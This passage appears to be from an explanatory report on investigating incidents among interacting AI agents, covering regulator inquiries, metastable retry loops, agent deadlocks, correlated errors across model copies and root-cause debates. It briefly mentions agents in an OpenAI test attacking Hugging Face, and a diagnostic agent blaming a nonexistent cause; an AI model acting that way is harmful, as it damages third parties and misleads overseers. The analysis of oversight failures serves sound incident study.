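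Four days later, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) ordered Rogers to answer detailed questions by 22 July. Canada's Telecommunications Act lets the CRTC demand information from telecom carriers, and from anyone else who holds information it needs to administer the Act. Rogers could mark parts of its answers as confidential, and the public version had many gaps. But the CRTC may still publish such material if it decides the public interest outweighs the harm.

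The CRTC also commissioned an independent review from Xona Partners, a consultancy, and published a summary in July 2024. The review found that Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk, but that its risk-assessment software lowered the rating after the earlier stages went well. This was a latent defect in how Rogers approved changes, and fixing the filter alone would not have removed it.

The Rogers inquiry was easier than an inquiry into the tomato order would be, because one company owned the network that failed. The CRTC's power over third parties is the more relevant precedent. An authority with a similar power over companies that use agents could ask the retailer, the supplier and the freight company for their logs, and the model's maker for the version history. It would need to act faster than the Rogers review did, because after two years the logs would probably be gone and the model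 withdrawn.

### Should there be an independent investigator?

Some proposals don't go as far as creating an investigating body. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that the US government require disclosure of severe AI incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. It also suggests that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Insurers could do this without a new law, and companies would have a good reason to produce their logs, since they want their claims paid. But the retailer's insurer and the supplier's insurer would have opposite interests, and neither would have to publish what it learned.

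A database has a different weakness because it contains only what companies know and choose to submit. If the retailer reported a misread pack size and the supplier reported a skipped check, readers might not realise that the two reports concerned the same order, because the names would have been removed.

An independent body could put the two together. It could order every company involved to preserve its logs, then read those logs in confidence and publish the causes without revealing trade secrets. It could have each company re-run its own agent under supervision, so no company would have to hand over its model. Its staff would also gain experience from case to case, which is not possible at a company that has one serious incident in ten years. The company under investigation would not set the limits of the investigation, whereas OpenAI did set them for METR.

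Companies might respond by writing less down, since their lawyers will advise against keeping frank logs if these could expose them to a lawsuit. Pustozerova and colleagues answer this objection with the EU's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove names, and avoid punishing the people who report. It is less clear that this arrangement would suit a commercial dispute, where the retailer wants compensation and will look for grounds for it in whatever the investigators publish.

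A new investigative body also faces practical objections. Agents can operate across several countries, and no national body could compel all the companies involved to cooperate. A central collection of logs would attract thieves. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately cause an incident to force the victim to reveal confidential information in its report. Few companies connect their agents to other companies' agents yet, so the body might have little to investigate at first.

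The United States has tried something similar for computer security. Its Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts to examine major incidents. In 2024 it published a highly critical report on a break-in at Microsoft. The board could not compel evidence, so it depended on companies' cooperation. The Department of Homeland Security could also dismiss its members, and did so in January 2025 while they were investigating intrusions into American phone companies.

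On balance, the case for a body with legal powers seems strong for severe incidents and for new kinds of failure that other companies need to know about. The body would have to be able to decline other cases, or minor ones such as misplaced orders would overwhelm it. The tomato companies would probably have to settle their dispute under their contracts, and the retailer could demand the supplier's logs only if the two companies had agreed to this before the agents began trading.

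## Incidents with no single cause

An investigator who obtains every company's logs may still be unable to name one cause. Agents can fail together in ways they don't fail alone, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out, so there is some truth in the common explanation that the incident had no root cause or "emerged" from the system. But that explanation covers at least four situations, which need different repairs.

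| Situation | Example | Is the cause missing, plural or unknown? |
|---|---|---|
| Several faults, each needed | The original tomato order | Plural; repairing any one fault is enough |
| Several faults, each enough | The duplicated tomato order | Plural, though the but-for test finds no cause; every fault needs repair |
| A loop that outlasts its trigger | AWS's lease manager, still overloaded after the DNS repair | Plural; the trigger explains the start and the loop explains the duration. The loop is often unknown at first |
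| Acceptable behaviour by every agent, harmful in combination | Agents that each hold something another agent needs | Not missing, but in the rules the agents share, which no agent's log may show |

An incident has no cause only if no change to anything could have prevented it, and that isn't true of any of these situations. More often, the cause is unknown. For example, nobody can say how far prices would have fallen in May 2010 without the large sale. When experts flag different steps in the same log, their disagreement doesn't show that the failure had no cause. A run that gradually loses its chance of success has many small causes, even if no single step was decisive.

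### Failures that outlast their trigger

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes metastable failures, in which a temporary event overloads a system and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the event ends. A system is stable if it always recovers from a temporary overload by itself, and vulnerable if it works normally but a large enough trigger could start an overload that sustains itself.

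Companies run vulnerable systems because they are cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the database can support 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database and time out. The cache then stays empty because it needs answers from the database to refill.

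Retries can produce a similar loop. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A program that gets no reply within a few seconds tries again, up to three attempts in all. A brief fault stops the server, and a queue builds up. When the server comes back, it works through the queue in order, so by the time it reaches a request, the sender has already given up on it. Every request therefore times out, every sender makes three attempts, and the load is

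700 × 3 = 2,100 requests a second.

The fault has gone and every part works, but the server spends all its time on answers that nobody is waiting for. If engineers try to end this by reducing demand alone, they need

3 × demand < 1,000, or demand below about 333.

Demand of 600 requests a second would have been harmless before the fault, but it is now nearly twice the level from which the system can recover. The backlog also delays recovery. After a minute in the loop, 66,000 requests are waiting. If demand drops to 300 requests a second, the server still receives 900 attempts a second, so the queue shrinks by only 100 a second and takes eleven minutes to clear.

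Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this threshold, which is the system's capacity divided by the largest amplification its retries and other responses can cause. If normal demand is below the threshold, the system can't have a metastable failure. One database cluster they found was running at 10–30% of capacity when a severe trigger hit, and it recovered by itself. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on the trigger. In the example, the server will recover if the fault ends before senders average 1.43 attempts per request, because 700 × 1.43 is about 1,000.

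Engineers can also change the loop. Allowing two attempts instead of three raises the threshold only to 500, which is still below the demand of 700. Allowing retries for at most one request in ten raises it to about 909, which is high enough. The server could also skip requests whose senders have stopped waiting. If it picked 1,000 of the 2,100 live requests at random, the load would fall to about 1,430 in the next round of attempts, then to 1,020 and then to 720. The loop depends on both the retries and the server answering expired requests, so fixing either one stops it.

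Huang's team searched more than 600 public incident reports to find out how common such failures are (Huang, 2022). They identified 21 metastable failures and added one from Twitter, where some of the team worked. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or latent bugs, about 35% were surges in load, and 45% of the incidents had more than one trigger. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable.

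Many reports gave little detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement, and they marked some cases as only plausible. Companies also publish reports mainly about serious outages, so the survey can't show how often a loop starts and dies out unnoticed. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls these failures rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported outages.

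Some loops don't involve retries. At Twitter, long queues increased the work of clearing unused memory, which slowed the software and made the queues longer. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at a gaming company in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

These two groups of researchers disagree about whether metastable failures have a root cause. Huang and colleagues say that the failure emerges from features that normally make the system faster, so the root cause is not a specific bug or hardware failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reply that every failure comes from a fault, and that this one is in how the parts fit together. Each part responds to a shock in a way that is meant to stabilise it but destabilises another part. In their simulation of a retry storm, longer waits between retries ended the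 failure, and giving new requests priority over retries could also end it. The disagreement is partly about the word "fault", but Farahbakhsh and colleagues' description is more useful to an investigator because it points to something that engineers can change.

A loop is easy to miss. Engineers often begin by fixing the trigger, and Huang's team suspects they mistake it for the root cause. AI investigators have similar trouble. *SREGym* (2026), a test of AI agents that diagnose outages, included metastable failures, and no agent identified how the trigger interacted with the condition that sustained the failure. Some agents stopped the failure anyway, but another saw a 300-millisecond gap in the traces, blamed a nonexistent network rule, and never restarted the stuck software.

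### Agents that keep asking for confirmation

Agents can create a feedback loop by being careful. Suppose the supplier's ordering agent can handle 1,000 messages a minute and normally receives 700 orders a minute from customers' buying agents. Its stock database fails for a few minutes. The buying agents get no reply, so they send two more messages for each order to ask whether it arrived. The ordering agent now receives 2,100 messages a minute and reads them in the sequence they arrive. Even after the database recovers, its replies come too late to prevent more follow-ups. Since each order now produces three messages, the ordering agent can catch up only if orders fall below about 333 a minute.

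Questions can also lead to more questions. The ordering agent might ask a buying agent to confirm that an order isn't a duplicate, and the buying agent might ask which order it means before confirming anything. If each message to the ordering agent leads on average to r more, one order produces

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) messages, as long as r is below 1.

The average is two messages if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9, and it has no limit if r is 1 or more. The ordering agent reaches its capacity when r is 0.3, because 700/0.7 = 1,000. It could therefore be overloaded even though most conversations are short and end properly.

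A program's retry limit is in its settings, but r depends on how agents interpret each other's messages. It may rise during an incident if agents take a delay as a sign of trouble. An investigator can estimate r by restoring many conversations and letting the agents continue. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical models and simulations to predict when an ordinary service is vulnerable. Similar models, given the estimate of r, might predict when a system of agents is vulnerable without running every agent again.

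To test for a loop, the investigator should restore the agents to their state midway through the incident, but with the database working. If they still can't catch up, the loop is continuing without its trigger. The investigator should then change one link in the loop, for example by having ordinary software answer repeated questions with the order's status. Each test needs several runs because agents sometimes leave a loop by chance. If each message has a 5% chance of ending the loop, there is about a 50% chance that the conversation will still be going after 13 messages.

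*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for endless loops and reported 74 possible cases. Unlimited retries, tool calls and conversations between agents accounted for 47 of them. One program called its model again whenever it couldn't read the reply, with no limit on attempts, time or cost. The scan identified code that could loop forever but didn't measure how often that happens. It could also miss a loop between two companies' agents if one ends every conversation after 20 messages and the other opens a new one each time.

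Such a loop can run without producing any errors. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) reports simulated conversations in which neither agent moved the other towards a result, and compares them to customer-service chats that stay polite but never resolve anything. An investigator searching the logs for error messages would probably find none.

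### When every agent behaves acceptably

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested agents on a classic computer science problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. Picking up the nearest free fork is sensible, but if all five agents pick up the fork on their left at once, they reach a deadlock, in which nobody can eat.

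When five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash acted at the same time without messages, they deadlocked in 90% of 30 trials. One round of messages before each move hardly helped (87%). The researchers then found several changes that each brought the rate down to zero in 20 or 30 trials:

- letting the agents exchange three rounds of messages before each move;
- telling every second agent to reach for its other fork first;
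- telling the agents to vary when they reach for a fork;
- making them take turns.

Each of these is a minimal repair set with one member. The failure therefore had several possible repairs, though no one agent was faulty. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules of interaction, not the model's capability, determine the outcome. That goes a little too far, since GPT-5.2 deadlocked in only 25% of trials under the original rules. But agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in 13%, so the better models had no clear advantage over chance.

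Calling an action "acceptable" is also a judgement about what is normal. Holding a fork while waiting for another is reasonable for an agent that has the table to itself, but less reasonable for one that knows four others are hungry. When a failure stays inside one company, the cause is usually a design decision that somebody can change. Reid and colleagues warn that failures between companies can be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls, so nobody can repair the cause alone even when it is known.

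### The same model, the same mistake

Agents can fail together without exchanging messages. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect coloured balls. A ball counted only if exactly one agent reached for it. With the temperature at zero, the pair never finished. Both reached for the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Labelling them "Leader" and "Follower" didn't help.

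More randomness helps only partly. Two agents that choose independently from eight balls, with the same probabilities, pick different balls at most 7/8 of the time. Agents did better when each worked out a division of the work from the scene and then took the part that matched its role. They succeeded 99.6% of the time in the full set of tests, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other.

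Agents that run on the same model might seem, in the logs, to be copying each other, although neither influenced the other. Their similar behavior comes from the model, which they shared before the incident began.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. One way to make software reliable is to have several teams write the same program, then choose the output by vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the 27 versions were each very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input far more often than expected.

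Copies of one model have even more in common. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) gave three copies of a model the same record of a card game and asked each how a certain player interpreted hints. Where the record contained evidence, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. All three copies were wrong together 16% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5, compared with the 3.4% and 0.15% expected if their errors had been independent.

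The researchers express this as the number of independent observers who would all fail together as often as the copies do, which is the logarithm of the joint error rate divided by the logarithm of the single error rate. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 to only 1.11. Opus 5.5 made fewer errors, but its copies were more likely to make the same ones.

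Suppose a model misreads 2% of price lists. If each copy's errors are independent, three copies will all misread the same list about once in 125,000 lists. If the errors come from a layout that every copy misreads, and one list in 50 has that layout, all three will misread the same 2% of lists. Each copy is 98% accurate in both cases, so measuring a single copy's accuracy can't distinguish between them.

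After the tomato order, an investigator could have 20 fresh copies of the buying agent read the same price list separately. If nearly all misread it, a standby or a checker built on the same model would probably have misread it too. If only one does, the incident was mostly bad luck. The investigator should then have other models read the same list. If they also fail, the list is probably confusing, and the supplier should rewrite it. Beaumaster and Schrater found that most shared errors came from cases that were hard for every model. But for Opus 5.5, joint errors were 1.66 times as common as that difficulty predicted. Mixing models removed this excess but not the errors caused by the shared difficulty.

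Using models from different companies is only a partial safeguard against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions anyway.

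Comparing models in pairs can still underestimate the risk that every safeguard fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same maths problems. Every model failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. An investigator who wants to know how often three checks fail together should therefore count the cases in which all three failed.

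The test should also compare agents with and without messages between them. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that errors were often more strongly correlated when agents worked in a chain or debated. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), debate reduced the differences between agents' estimates by 93% but typically reduced their shared error by only about 1%.

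Shared errors make some incidents more common and others less common. Suppose two agents are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time, and at least one is wrong 36% of the time. If they share every error, both figures are 20%. An incident that requires both agents to be wrong becomes five times as common, while one that requires only one of them to be wrong becomes less common. Running a check on the same model as the agent it supervises is therefore a poor design, because the check matters only when that agent is wrong.

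### The case against root causes

Several accident researchers think investigators should stop looking for root causes. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems where small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can step in. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. AI agents that act within seconds on each other's free text seem to fit this description.

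In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, a doctor who studied medical accidents, wrote that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong". Cook argued that complex systems always contain faults but also have many defences, so an accident needs several faults at once, none of them enough by itself. Investigators who know the outcome single out one fault partly because people want something to blame.

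Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) describes accidents that build up through decisions that seemed reasonable at the time. Before Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in 2000, the airline had repeatedly, with approval, increased the time between lubrications of a part in the tail. The part eventually wore out. Identifying the worn part doesn't explain why the interval kept growing.

A similar pressure makes companies run vulnerable computer systems. Brooker (2021), a cloud engineer who reviewed the paper by Bronson's team, thought it overstated its novelty. It reminded him of the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's argument that the pressure to save money and effort pushes work towards the limit of what is safe.

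Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment on separately written programs, developed an alternative model called STAMP. In this model, an accident happens when a system fails to enforce a safety rule, even if every part works. Investigators using the related method, CAST, first identify the rule and everyone who was supposed to enforce it, including managers and regulators. They then examine what each one did and knew, and why their actions made sense to them.

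For the tomato order, the rule might be that a delivery must fit in the warehouse. The retailer's spending limit and the supplier's size check both helped to enforce it, but nobody had told either agent how much space there was. In the retry example, the rule is that load must stay below capacity. The senders broke it because they took silence to mean that their message was lost, when it meant that the server was overloaded. An investigator who looked only for broken parts could miss both problems.

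### Why repairs still need a target

These arguments show why a single label leaves so much out, but they don't rule out identifying what to change. If an accident needed several faults together, as Cook says, repairing any one of them would have prevented it. Some accidents don't fit Cook's description. In the duplicated order, for example, either fault was enough by itself. A minimal repair set gives engineers a target in both cases without implying that there was only one cause.

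Some faults also matter far more than others. Fixing the supplier's database removes one trigger, while limiting repeated questions protects the ordering agent from any trigger that slows its replies. If a company has time to repair only three of twenty contributing factors, investigators can rank them by how many other incidents each repair would prevent, what it would cost and whether it might cause new problems. Huang's survey can help with this ranking, since retries sustained more than half of the failures it found.

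Blaming a whole system can also excuse the people who own it. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who criticised Perrow's theory, noted that a similar valve failure had happened at another plant about 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, and that the warning hadn't reached the operators. Better management could have fixed that, however complex the plant was. Likewise, attributing the attack on Hugging Face to 1,200 interacting agents would be true but would leave out that OpenAI's staff had received an alert about the agents' message board in June and let the test continue.

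But naming a single root cause can excuse people too. If the report on the tomato order names only the misread pack size, the supplier has no reason to fix its check. CAST avoids both problems fairly well because investigators using it identify what each person or organisation was responsible for. It doesn't rank the repairs, so investigators still need to do that.

### What a report can state instead

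An investigator can replace the root-cause field with several separate findings. The table shows an example for the overloaded ordering agent, using invented evidence.

| Finding | What the report would say | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The supplier's stock database failed for four minutes | High; the database's log and the agents' tool calls agree |
| Conditions | Demand was 700 messages a minute, above the safe level of 333; buying agents could ask about an order twice | High for the supplier's own figures; medium for the retailers' settings, which they described but didn't show |
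| Loop | Late replies led to more questions, which made the replies later | High; the overload continued in 19 of 20 reruns with the database working |
| Minimal repair sets | {retailers allow a second message for at most one order in ten} or {supplier skips expired messages} | Medium; each worked in a simulation, but no company has tried it in real use |
| Absent safeguards | No alert for old messages in the queue; nobody on duty with authority to pause orders | High that they were absent; low that an alert alone would have shortened the incident |

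"Repair the database" isn't one of the repair sets because any other delay of the same length could have started the loop. The database still needs repairing, but the report should make clear that this prevents only one trigger. Each repair set names the company that has to act. The supplier can start skipping expired messages without anyone else's agreement, so that change should probably come first.

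Each finding has its own confidence rating, as in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example. An investigator can be sure of the trigger and unsure of the loop, or the reverse if several things went wrong at once. A report should also list the explanations the investigators rejected, as Cloudflare's did, and the evidence against them.

If some questions remain unanswered, investigators should state what evidence would answer them. Readers know which records to request if investigators write that "the retailers' logs for those ten minutes would show whether their agents asked more than twice," but not if they write only that "the failure was emergent."

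Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that there may be no single truth about an incident, because the people involved can experience it as different "realities". That is a good reason to print the supplier's and the retailers' accounts side by side where they disagree about what each agent was supposed to do. But the companies can count how many messages arrived and test whether the ordering agent recovers when it skips the expired ones.
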